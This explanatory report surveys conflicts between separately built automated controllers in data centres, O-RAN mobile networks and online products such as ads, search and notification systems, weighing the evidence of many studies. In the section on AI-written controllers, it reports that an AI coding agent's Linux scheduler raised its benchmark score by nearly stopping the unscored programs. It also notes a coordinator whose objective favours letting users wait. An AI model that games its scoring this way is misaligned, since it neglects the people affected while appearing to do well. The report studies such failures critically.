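An IBM study from the same year put a coordinator above two agents with different aims. Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, used a performance agent that distributed web requests among servers and a power agent that could turn servers off. A coordinating agent told both of them which servers to use. Its policy came from a joint objective, which was in effect

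U = 1000 / (1 + e^(0.01(T − 1000))) − 1.2P,

where T is the average response time in milliseconds and P is the power in watts. (The formula as printed would reward slow responses, which appears to be a sign error.) A response time of one second, the target, earns 500 points, and each watt costs 1.2.

The researchers first measured response times and power with one, two and three servers running. They used those measurements to calculate how many servers to run for each number of clients, so the coordinating agent only had to look up the number. They then replayed four days of requests made to a NASA website in 1995, at ten times the original speed, and estimated from this that the policy would save 25.7 percent of the energy over a week. Average response times were longer, but they met the one-second target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals.

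The study compared the coordinated agents with servers that stayed on all the time, so it shows that coordination can work, but not that the two agents would have done worse alone. The servers never turned off during the test. It ran at ten times normal speed, and the machines took too long to restart at that pace, so the power agent only reported them as off and counted 10 watts for each.

The test never triggered the most instructive rule in the policy, because the load never went above 55 clients. The system was to use one server for fewer than 17 clients, two for 17 to 33, three for 34 to 56, and only one again above 57. At that load, even three servers would miss the target. Under the formula, a two-second response earns less than a tenth of a point, so a ten-second response scores almost the same, while every watt saved earns 1.2 points. As Das and colleagues point out, the system would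 therefore score best by saving electricity and letting everyone wait. The coordinator would be following its objective perfectly while failing its users at the busiest time.

### When AI writes the controller

Most of the controllers in these studies are simple enough that an engineer can read their rules and see why they fail. That may change as companies use AI to write controllers. In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) asked an AI coding agent to write a scheduler for Linux, an operating system common on servers. They scored each attempt by its improvement over Linux's standard scheduler on four test workloads.

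One workload combined 11 programs that were always busy with 44 that worked briefly and then slept. The score counted only the work of the 11 busy programs, and the AI-written scheduler raised it partly by almost stopping the other 44. Across the four workloads it had practised on, the scheduler's average improvement was 3.95 times, compared with 3.08 for Polymorph, the researchers' own system. On two new workloads, it lost that lead, with an improvement of 2.16 times compared with Polymorph's 2.19.

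An agent that learned to raise app installs could likewise neglect a harm it isn't scored on, such as battery drain. This extrapolates from technical controllers to a commercial one, since every controller in these experiments manages speed or power and none is rewarded for keeping a person's attention.

Polymorph uses a language model only at the start, when a coding agent writes an adjustable scheduler and a simple program to tune it. Every two seconds, the tuning program checks how busy the processor is and chooses one of three settings. A setting that suits one kind of work can slow another badly. Giving each program a long turn on the processor nearly doubled the output of the programs that were always busy. But when a database shared the processor with such programs, the slowest 1 percent of its requests took over 4.4 seconds under the same setting, up from over 18 milliseconds.

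Sysman and colleagues also tested Polymorph on the part of Linux that decides which data to keep in memory. Turning off *readahead*, which loads data before a program requests it, increased throughput by 37 to 63 percent on some workloads. On two others, it reduced throughput by 9 to 13 percent when Linux used a particular rule for removing old data. A readahead setting that one team chose under one removal rule could therefore slow the system after another team changed the rule. The researchers tested the scheduler and the memory policy separately, so nobody yet knows whether two such AI-written controllers would work well together on one machine.

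## Simulations and test networks: energy saving against other goals in mobile networks

Raghavendra and colleagues coordinated five kinds of controller that companies sold for the same data centres. Mobile network operators have a similar problem, but with more companies involved. Mobile networks used about 290 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and up to 87 percent of it went to the radio access network, the part that connects phones by radio, according to *Fundamentals of Energy-Efficient Hardware Configurations for Wireless Links with Sleep Modes* (Enqvist, Cavdar and colleagues, 2026). Operators can save power by turning equipment down when few people need it, but if they do this at the wrong time, people lose calls.

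A base station serves one or more *cells*, the areas in which phones connect to it. Under standards from the O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network) Alliance, an industry group, an operator can install control apps from different companies on one platform, where they can all act on the same cells. Engineers call the apps that act within a second xApps and the slower ones rApps. An energy saver switches quiet cells off or lowers their transmit power. A load balancer moves phones from crowded cells to emptier ones. A handover app decides when a moving phone should change cells so that its call doesn't drop, and a coverage app strengthens the signal where it is weak.

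*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, cites an industry estimate that more than 50 companies are building such apps. The operator usually can't inspect or retrain the apps it buys. Mobile networks are one of the most thoroughly studied cases of separately built controllers sharing a system.

### One quiet cell

Suppose three neighbouring cells, A, B and C, are running late in the evening, and B has few users.

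1. The energy saver switches B off. B's phones move to A, which becomes crowded.
2. The load balancer changes A's *handover offset*, a correction to the signal comparison that decides when a phone changes cells. Phones near A's edge now move to C sooner.
3. Some of them move while C's signal is still too weak, and their calls drop.
4. The handover app reacts to the dropped calls by changing the offset back. Phones stay in A for longer, A becomes crowded again, and the load balancer repeats step 2.

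The load balancer might also treat B's lack of traffic as spare capacity and send phones towards a cell that can't take calls until it wakes up.

The load balancer and the handover app conflict directly because they set the same offset. If the coverage app tilted A's antenna while the load balancer changed the offset, the conflict would be indirect, since both settings move the boundary between cells. The energy saver causes an implicit conflict if nobody has listed its effect on dropped calls. The handover app's engineers would find more dropped calls in their logs but no mention of cell B.

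*A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) describes a test in which switching cells off had essentially no effect on users' download speeds while the load was low. In the tested design, a slow app sets the thresholds at which a fast app turns cells off and on, so the two don't compete.

### Where the three kinds of conflict come from

Engineers first described the problem before O-RAN, in 4G networks, where automatic functions for load balancing and handover often adjusted the same settings. They distinguished conflicts over a parameter from conflicts over a measurement. One company usually supplied all the functions, so it could list their interactions in advance. Later designs replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones, which made such lists harder to write, and O-RAN then opened the platform to competing suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance introduced the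 terms direct, indirect and implicit conflict. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues classify parameter conflicts as direct and measurement conflicts as indirect or implicit.

Researchers still apply the terms differently, so counts of conflicts are hard to compare. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran a real cell with five phones for 17 minutes. One app divided the cell's capacity among three *slices* (portions of the network for different groups of users), and another guaranteed individual phones a minimum share. Their detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's limit; 49 indirect conflicts, in which all the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity; and 11 implicit conflicts, in which a slice's share changed at least four times within a short window.

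The counts of 147 direct and 49 indirect conflicts follow from the design of the experiment. The second app guaranteed 40 percent of the cell to one phone in each slice, or 120 percent in total, while the first app never gave any slice more than 39 percent. Each full set of guarantees therefore had to produce three direct conflicts and one indirect one, which explains the three-to-one ratio. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds. Only the 11 implicit conflicts depended on how demand varied during the run. The experiment confirms that software can detect contradictory commands on real equipment, but it doesn't show how often ordinary apps will conflict.

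### Detection, resolution and checking

To detect conflicts, the platform needs a list of the parameters each app sets and the measurements each parameter affects. It can then hold each command briefly and compare it with other apps' recent commands for the same cell before passing it to the base station. This catches direct conflicts, and also indirect ones if the list groups related parameters, such as antenna tilt and the handover offset.

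The platform can't detect an implicit conflict this way, because the link isn't on the list. It has to wait until a measurement gets worse and then look for the cause. More traffic or a weaker radio signal can have the same effect, so the platform has to estimate what would have happened without the suspected command. Difference rewards require the same kind of estimate, which is as hard to get right here as it is there.

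Once the platform has found a conflict, it chooses a response and makes sure the base station carries it out. It should then check whether the measurement recovers and whether the conflict comes back. Of these steps, researchers have worked mostly on choosing the response. Wadud and colleagues list 106 papers, each under one main stage, with 38 under resolution (choosing the response), four under enforcement and five under checking afterwards.

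Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, argue that even good decisions should be checked again later. The energy saver may be right to switch off cell B at 11 pm, but the cell may be needed half an hour later when a nearby concert ends. They propose that the platform record the assumptions behind each decision and reconsider the decision when one of them stops being true. So far, this is a design outline that has not been tested experimentally.

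### Priority on real phones

The simplest response is to cancel one of the two commands. With a fixed priority, the platform always cancels the same app's command. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this with a real radio and three Samsung phones in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*.

Two apps divided one cell's capacity between slices A and B every ten seconds. One gave slice A a share that grew with its number of phones, and the other always split the capacity evenly. With one phone in each slice, both apps chose an even split. When a third phone joined slice A, the first app gave that slice about 58 percent of the capacity, while the second still gave it 50. The apps then kept overwriting each other's settings, and in one run a phone's download speed repeatedly swung by a factor of more than two.

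The researchers did ten runs without any conflict resolution and ten in which the first app always had priority. Priority cut the average variation in download speed (its standard deviation) by 78 percent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average speed rose by 6 percent, but this could be chance because speed varied so much from run to run.

The steadier speeds help anyone on a video call. But rejecting every conflicting command from the second app has much the same effect as switching that app off, and speeds would probably have been steady too if the even-split app had always had priority. The experiment therefore shows the value of giving one app priority, but not that the operator chose the right app. The researchers also didn't measure what slice B lost.

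### Scheduling, bargaining and learning

Another approach is to choose which apps run at any moment. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) simulated four radio units and 16 users. One app set the transmit power and the other assigned blocks of radio spectrum to users. Both aimed to send as much data as possible, but each had trained with the other resource divided equally. When both ran without coordination, performance fell by 5 percent with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16 percent with heavy traffic and fast-moving users. For example, the power app could assign power to a block that no user had.

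Cinemre and colleagues then trained a scheduler to decide which apps should be active, based on traffic and users' speed. In the first version, the scheduler chose between the two trained apps, and a deactivated app's last settings stayed in force. This worked better than running both apps without coordination but worse than running either one alone. In the second version, the scheduler could replace either app with a simple rule that divided the resource equally. This gave the best results, probably because the rule put the remaining app back in the conditions it had trained for. If so, an arbiter that switches an agent off should also restore a sensible default.

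Priority and scheduling both choose between apps, while bargaining sets a value between their requests. In the designs that Wadud and colleagues survey, each function typically reports its preferred settings and how much it would benefit from them. A central controller then multiplies the functions' benefits for each setting and picks the setting with the highest product, as in Nash bargaining. One team found that weighting the functions improved the result by up to 7.7 percent in an artificial example with two functions, but by only 2 percent in a simulation of Hamburg's network.

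The weakness is that a function can misreport its needs. In a simulation with five cells, one function that overstated its needs lowered overall performance by 10 percent. Adding some randomness to the controller's decisions makes such manipulation harder, but none of the surveyed studies uses payments or another scheme that would make accurate reporting each function's best strategy. This gap matters more when the functions come from competing companies than when one company built them all.

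A platform can also test possible compromises before choosing one. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) applies this to an energy saver and a coverage app that set the same transmit power. The tests run in a *digital twin*, a simulation that receives data from the real network, so inaccurate predictions by the twin can lead to a poor compromise.

Learned coordination means training apps together or training another system to decide between them. In simulations, apps trained together often do better than apps trained alone, but suppliers would have to share their apps for training. Another method merges several trained apps into one model, which needs retraining whenever the operator adds an app. A system that learns on a live network also has to try some bad settings on real customers.

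Wadud and colleagues conclude that the published results don't show that either learning or fixed rules work better in general, because the studies use different simulators, scenarios and measures. Fixed priority has the advantage of having been tested on physical equipment. It also has the clearest drawback, since one app's goal gets no weight whenever there is a conflict.

### Triage: when to leave a conflict alone

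All these methods assume that the platform should resolve every conflict it finds. But stepping in takes time and computation and may interrupt something useful, while some conflicts disappear by themselves. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) propose that the platform first estimate the net benefit of stepping in:

net benefit = ηL − ξu − C.

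L is the expected loss if the platform does nothing, and η is the share of that loss that a given resolution method should remove. The uncertainty about the conflict, u, ranges from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how heavily it counts against the method. C is the method's overhead, including computation, extra messages, delay and disruption.

To estimate L, the platform takes a score from earlier tests for how badly the two apps conflict and multiplies it by how far the affected measurement has fallen. It raises the result if the drop lasts, spreads to more cells, affects an important measurement or comes at a busy time. Harmful conflicts in the past also raise L, and conflicts that ended by themselves lower it.

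The platform calculates the net benefit of six methods and takes the highest. If that figure is below −0.02, it tolerates the conflict. If the figure is above 0.18 and the uncertainty is at most 0.70, it resolves the conflict. Otherwise it waits and checks again, but after two delays it resolves the conflict anyway.

Suppose the loss L is 0.25 and the best method removes 88 percent of it, a benefit of 0.22. An uncertainty of 0.4, multiplied by a ξ of 0.05, subtracts 0.02. Using the method subtracts another 0.05, leaving a net benefit of 0.15. This is positive but below the threshold of 0.18, so the platform waits rather than stepping in.

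The researchers simulated four apps, nine radio units and 100 users in 30 runs, with an average of 118 conflicts per run. Triage delayed 66.8 percent of them, resolved 19.8 percent and tolerated 13.4 percent. The researchers also calculated how three simpler rules would have scored on the same conflicts:

| Rule | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
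| Never step in | 0 | None | 0 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Step in if the net benefit is above zero | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| Always step in | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Benefit per conflict is a better guide to what the network gains than benefit per intervention, because the formula already subtracts a penalty for each intervention. Per conflict, triage did worse than always stepping in, and acting on any positive net benefit did about 1.7 times as well as triage. Wadud and colleagues emphasise the benefit per intervention, which was 3.9 times as high for triage as for always stepping in. Nearly half of triage's interventions happened only because the platform had run out of delays, and these brought a fifth of the benefit of the others.

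The positive-benefit rule still left more than half of the conflicts alone, and it scored better than intervening in every conflict. So the results support tolerating some conflicts, but not the extra caution in the thresholds. Even that support is limited, because all the scores come from the researchers' own model of costs and losses. The simulated network didn't carry out the decisions, so nobody measured whether they would have improved its performance.

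### Triage with the network responding

In a follow-up study, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated 13 base stations and 117 devices, with each decision affecting what happened next. A coverage app requested more transmit power in the same cells where an energy-saving app requested less.

The operator wanted the weakest signal in each cell to stay at or above −95 dBm, on a scale where numbers closer to zero are stronger. If one app asks for 1 decibel more and the other for 1 decibel less, the requests cancel out, and the platform predicts that the signal will stay as it is. In earlier runs, 95 percent of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels of the true value. The platform therefore does one of three things:

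- If the signal is at −91.64 dBm or above, an error of that size would still leave it strong enough, so the platform accepts both requests.
- If it is below −98.36 dBm, it would be too weak even with a favourable error, so the platform blocks or reduces the power cut.
- In between, the platform holds back the power cut and checks again half a second later. After two such delays it decides how much of the cut, if any, is safe.

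The study compared this with accepting every request and with a fixed priority for the coverage app. The table gives averages over 20 runs:

| Policy | Data rate (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Signal too weak at the time of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every request | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage app always wins | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

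Triage did best on all three measures, though it used only 0.7 percent less energy than fixed priority. Accepting the energy saver's power cuts used the most energy. A stronger signal may have let the base stations send the same data in less time, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

Leaving conflicts alone can explain little of the gain, because triage accepted fewer than 5 percent of the conflicting requests unchanged. In one run that Wadud and colleagues describe in detail, fixed priority overrode the energy saver in all 400 conflicts, while triage intervened in 280, delayed a decision in 101 and left 19 alone. They report this as 30 percent fewer interventions, but acknowledge that the reduction is under 5 percent if delays count as interventions, since a delay also holds back the power cut. The simulation is better evidence for adjusting the response to the strength of the signal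 than for tolerating conflicts.

### Predicting the harm before deployment

An operator would want to know how badly two apps will interfere before installing them, but testing every pair at every operating speed would take too long. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) run each app alone, record how often each setting and each level of performance occurs, and combine the two records mathematically to predict the interference.

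Their method relies on the fact that when two apps set the same parameter, the latest command wins. An app that sends commands more often should therefore have more influence. If app i sends a command every τᵢ seconds, its record gets the weight

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ).

If an energy saver acts every 2 seconds and a speed-maximising app acts every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. Suppose a phone gets less than 1 megabit per second 60 percent of the time when only the energy saver runs, and 12 percent of the time when only the speed-maximising app runs. The predicted share with both running is then 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 12 = 52 percent.

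The researchers tested this on Colosseum, a laboratory that uses real radio hardware and imitates the signal conditions between devices, here those in central Rome. One base station served three devices, and the apps ran together at three combinations of speeds. For each combination, they took the largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For download speed, this gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. The two apps' separate records differed by 0.34 on the same scale, so the prediction was more informative than assuming that either app would dominate.

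The method was less accurate for the amount of spectrum each app assigned, with a gap of 0.45 when the energy saver acted five times as often as the other app. Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute this partly to a rule that makes the energy saver leave enough spectrum to meet current requests. Because of this rule, the energy saver rarely reached its lowest settings when the other app was also running. The method assumes that each app behaves the same alongside another app as it does alone. It should therefore work best for apps that ignore each other and worst for pairs like the agents in the notification-timing game, where each agent's best action depends on the other's.

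The experiment also shows why a conflict over settings is a poor measure of harm. The two apps' spectrum assignments differed almost completely (a gap of 0.99), but the effect on download speed was about a third as large. When traffic is light, a phone can lose a lot of spectrum before its owner has to wait.

### How strong the evidence is

Of the 71 O-RAN papers that Wadud and colleagues surveyed, 41 rely on simulation and 19 use a test network or a working control platform. All the surveyed studies of the older 4G functions are simulations. The physical tests are small, typically with one base station, a handful of phones and two apps, but the researchers are concerned about networks with dozens or hundreds of apps.

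Researchers also have few reliable examples of conflicts for training or testing a detector. Someone has to label each example with its true cause, which is rarely clear from a live network's records. Many detectors therefore learn from artificial data in which the researchers decided beforehand which apps conflict. The largest labelled collection that the survey describes has 22.6 million events, but they record messages arriving in the wrong order, which is a different fault. Some studies use real operators' records, including one with records from about 800 cells, but they use them to predict the effects of changes rather than to control a live network.

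The evidence is weakest for implicit conflicts, which are probably the most dangerous because nobody is looking for them. Wadud and colleagues found no study that detected an unlisted side effect on a physical test network, traced it to the responsible app, corrected it and confirmed that the network recovered. Studies of direct conflicts also often stop once the platform has chosen a response. An operator relying on this research would have good reason to expect a priority rule to stop two apps from overwriting each other, but much less reason to expect a warning about the energy saver in the cell B example.

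### What carries over to a phone

A phone maker could list its own agents' settings and their effects more easily than a network operator can for the apps it buys. For other companies' agents, the maker, like the operator, would have to rely on priorities and limits, or on records of how each agent behaves when run alone.

But a network operator can measure its main goals within seconds. It can count dropped calls, read a power meter and decide that a signal of −95 dBm is strong enough. These numbers don't measure customers' satisfaction directly, and none of these experiments included a survey of phone users, but a dropped call is bad for almost everyone. A late notification might not matter to the phone's owner, or it might mean a missed flight, and the battery controller has no measurement that distinguishes the two cases.

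This is a particular problem for triage, because L has to include every harm that matters. If the maker's estimate of L included battery charge and waiting time but left out the missed message, the phone would leave the conflict unresolved and record the decision as a saving.

Conflicts inside a phone can also develop much more slowly. The apps in Sultana and colleagues' experiment contradicted each other every ten seconds, so the problem was obvious within minutes. The battery controller and the store's recommender might take weeks to affect each other, and in that time the owner's habits may change for other reasons. One phone's log would rarely be enough to identify the cause, so the phone's maker would have to compare large groups of owners with different settings.

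## Online experiments: recommendations, advertising and notifications in one product

Every day, online companies run *A/B tests*, in which they give version A of a feature to one large random group of users and version B to another, then compare what the two groups do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 26 experts, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, which is long enough to count clicks and sales but often too short to see people tire of a feature.

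### Google's users learn to ignore ads

Adding ads to a page of search results can immediately bring in more money. But if the ads are poor, people gradually stop clicking on them, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. A two-week test can miss this because people still have the habits they formed before it began. In a longer test, one group sees different ads and has also learned to treat ads differently, so the difference in clicks mixes the two effects. Seasonal changes can also be larger than the effect of this learning.

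Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated the two effects:

1. Both groups see the same ads, to check that the groups are comparable.
2. For several months, one group sees the usual ads and the other sees the new version.
3. Both groups see the same ads again. Any difference in clicks now comes from what people learned in stage 2.

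This method gives no result until the experiment ends, so the researchers added a comparison they could make every day. Each day, they showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one, and compared their clicks with those of people who had seen the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so a difference in clicks again had to come from their past experience with the new version.

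Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click followed a curve that levelled off:

learned change after t days = L(1 − e^(−kt)),

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten.

The effect on revenue is a matter of accounting:

ad revenue = searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click.

Suppose a company shows 10 percent more ads and nothing else changes at first. Revenue would rise 10 percent in a short test. If people eventually clicked each ad 12 percent less often, revenue would end up at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a loss of about 3 percent.

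*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the page behind the ad. Google used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. It gave more weight in its ad ranking to people's satisfaction after a click, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to the paper, the cut benefited both users and the business. The model was based on few studies because each took about three months. The effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

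Google could profit from better ads because people can tell when an ad is poor and ignore the next one. A phone's owner whose battery runs down faster after installing a recommended game may not know why, so the store's data would not show them ignoring later recommendations in response.

### Two search engines in one shop

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, had two search engines that took sales from each other. The main search covers the whole platform, and the in-shop search a single seller's products. In *Learning to Collaborate*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2018) report that about 25 percent of shopping activity in Taobao's logs moved from the main search to an in-shop search, and 9 percent moved the other way. Different teams can tune such engines separately, and if the main search is tuned for its own sales, sending someone to a shop where they buy later doesn't count toward its target.

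Each engine ranks products by a weighted sum of features, such as popularity and the predicted click rate. The researchers trained the two engines together to choose the weights, seven for the main search and three for the in-shop search. Both learned from one critic, which estimated the total future reward from both searches. The reward was the product's price for a purchase, 1 for a click, −1 for neither and −5 if the person left without buying. The engines also shared a message of ten numbers, which another network updated at each step to summarise what the person had done and how the engines had ranked products. The in-shop search could therefore use what the person had just looked at elsewhere.

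The researchers tested this for seven days on 3 percent of users. The table shows average changes in sales relative to weights that engineers had set by hand in both engines:

| Main search | In-shop search | Main sales | In-shop sales | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | Trained alone | +0.03% | +2.05% | +0.66% |
| Trained alone | Hand-set | +5.02% | −1.17% | +3.09% |
| Trained alone | Trained alone | +5.00% | +0.87% | +3.72% |
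| Trained together | Trained together | +5.43% | +2.57% | +4.54% |

Improving only the main search reduced in-shop sales by 1.17 percent. Judging from the figures, the main search brought in about 69 percent of all sales, so this loss cancelled roughly a tenth of the main search's gain. Joint training beat separate training on all seven days. But it changed the goal, the shared information and the learning method at once, and the researchers didn't test the new learning method on separately trained engines. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from cooperation.

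They also measure sales rather than value to the shopper. In one example, a woman who had clicked on expensive skirts searched for "dress". The jointly trained engine showed her more expensive dresses from branded shops, which made her more likely to enter a shop. She may have wanted a more expensive dress, or she may have paid more than she needed to.

Two recent tests looked for such effects between parts of one shop. In *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026), a new recommender for a row of sponsored products at Allegro, an online marketplace, raised the row's ad revenue by about 50 percent with no statistically significant change in sales. *VCG* (2026) reports that a new way of choosing videos for a shop's feed raised the rate at which people watched at least half of a video by 50 percent in four weeks, while revenue and retention stayed stable. The researchers take this as proof that the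 feed took no sales from elsewhere. But stable results rule out only losses large enough for the test to detect, and the estimated increase in video viewing itself ranged from 22 to 78 percent.

### LinkedIn's arbiter for notifications

Each of LinkedIn's application teams once decided its own notification strategy, according to Team Related's *Architecting Your Customer Notification Strategy w/ Sandor Nyako* (2021). Social Media Today's *Confused or annoyed by the notifications you’re getting from and on LinkedIn?* quotes a LinkedIn engineer explaining that excessive messages led people to complain, turn notifications off and use the app less. One team's messages could therefore stop every other team from reaching a user.

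LinkedIn's solution was an arbiter called Air Traffic Controller. According to Apache Samza's *Air Traffic Controller with Samza at LinkedIn*, services put notification requests in a shared queue, and the arbiter decides what to send, when and by which channel. Digital Trends' *LinkedIn says it has a new plan for cutting email output* reports that complaints fell by 65 percent, but LinkedIn had already halved its emails before it announced the system, so the drop is evidence for sending less, not for the arbiter.

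LinkedIn first limited everyone to the same number of notifications a day. It then tested personal limits, which increased several measures of engagement, according to *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019). *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later LinkedIn system in which a learned policy decided whether to send each notification.

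Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a newer version in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*. At regular intervals, the system gathers all the notifications that services have proposed for a person, which can number in the hundreds. A ranking model picks the best one, so at most one goes out in each cycle. A second model then decides whether to send it as a push notification, show a badge on the app's icon or do nothing.

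The second model learned from past sequences of situations, actions and results. It predicts the range of results that could follow from the current situation, then picks the action that past data associate with a result near the top of that range. The results include predicted clicks, actual visits and a penalty for sending too many notifications. The model keeps these separate, so LinkedIn can adjust one without first setting a weight for each.

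In a live test, the new model increased visits by 0.72 percent compared with LinkedIn's previous learned policy. Both versions were central arbiters, so the test doesn't show how much LinkedIn gains from having one. Visits are also an imperfect measure of value, because people may open the app for a notification they would rather not have received.

Instagram leaves its existing ranking models in place and adds a penalty for repetition. According to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), each notification's score is

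R × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …,

where R is the score from the existing models. Each p is 1 if the notification resembles a recent one in some respect, such as its author or the part of Instagram it promotes, and 0 otherwise. Each w sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a notification scores 0.10 but repeats both a recent author (with w = 0.3) and a recent part of the app (with w = 0.5). Its score falls to 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, and a fresh notification with a score of 0.05 goes out instead.

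Meta reports that people received significantly fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them, but gives no figures. The click rate can rise even if people benefit less from the system. If Instagram cut a person's notifications from 20 to 10 and their clicks fell from four to three, the rate would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

### Short-term losses and long-term gains

People who are likely to click on a notification don't always need it. Meta (2022) explains that an earlier Instagram model sent daily digests mainly to very active users, many of whom would have seen the same stories anyway. The model predicted clicks rather than the difference a digest made, the distinction behind the difference reward. Meta saw a chance to send these users fewer digests, but warned that some might be active only because of the digests and could use Instagram less without them.

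Facebook ran a test in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. These users used Facebook less at first, so a test that stopped after a few weeks would have favoured sending more notifications. But the company kept the test running for a year, and by the end they used Facebook more than people who received the usual number. Facebook's data team also reported in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that these users were more satisfied.

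Sigerson and colleagues collect other cases in which the effect of a change shifted over time:

| Change | Short-term effect | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | People saw about 0.4% more posts after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

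But most experts at the workshop thought that complete reversals were rare. Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. Two months may still be too short in some cases. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effect of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The experts considered reversals more likely for changes to content quality, for pricing, and for games that push people hard to spend money. Heavy app promotion is somewhat like these games, since it can raise installs now and drive people away later. Short tests may therefore be less reliable for the promotion agent than for most software.

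### How companies measure user value

Companies often measure long-term value by *retention*, the share of people who keep using a product. It changes slowly. On social media, an effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. Retention is also a weak measure when switching products is expensive, because an owner who dislikes a phone's notifications may still keep the phone for years.

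Teams therefore look for early signs of retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that saving items and exploring varied content in depth predict retention best, while quick browsing through many items is often a misleading sign. People also returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

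An early sign can also stop predicting later behavior once a team tries to increase it. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, past experiments show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity after 7 days rises but may no longer predict activity after 60. In one test, Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine Bing worse, and people put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. A team that counted searches could have mistaken the rewording for greater interest in the product.

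Companies can ask people directly through surveys. In its year-long test, Facebook used predicted survey ratings to choose which notifications to keep. But only some people answer surveys, and they can't rate a message they never received. Notification data are also unrepresentative. According to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), people who allow notifications are more engaged than those a company most wants to reach.

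The same paper recommends *guardrails*, or limits that no launch may breach, on complaints, muting and opting out. These limits protect the other teams, because a person who turns notifications off may stop getting those teams' notifications too. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, the system predicts, among other things, how likely someone is to turn off push notifications.

*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a test, with several guardrail metrics, of a new model for recommending videos. People watched 9.26 percent more videos per session. Total viewing time fell by 0.03 percent, but the company considered changes under 1 percent too small to matter. Dislikes fell by 8.34 percent and likes hardly changed. The new model passed the test, though these mixed results make it hard to tell how much happier viewers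 were.

Small losses can also add up. If 20 launches each reduced viewing time by 0.9 percent, every one would stay within a 1 percent limit, but together they would reduce viewing time by about 17 percent. A company can detect this with a *holdout group*, a small random group that receives none of the changes, as Collis explains in slides for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Comparing this group with other users measures the combined effect of many launches, but it can't identify which of them caused the loss.

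### Testing two changes together

An ordinary A/B test measures the effect of one team's change while the other teams carry on with whatever they are doing. In one version of the battery and promotion game, user value is 2 at Heavy and Strict, 1 if only one agent changes and 10 if both do. Each team's test would show a fall of 1, so both teams would abandon their changes.

A *factorial test* would reveal this by randomly splitting users into four groups that get neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. Spotify defines the *interaction effect* as the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Here it is 8 − (−1 − 1) = 10.

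Such tests need many users. With four equal groups, the margin of error is twice as large for the interaction as for one change's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many users. Each further change doubles the number of groups. In *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page with 10 button colours, 5 payment flows, 6 pop-ups and 4 layouts, which make 1,200 combinations. They propose testing some combinations, estimating the rest from shared patterns and then concentrating on the most promising. So far, they have tried this only on past shopping data from Taobao.

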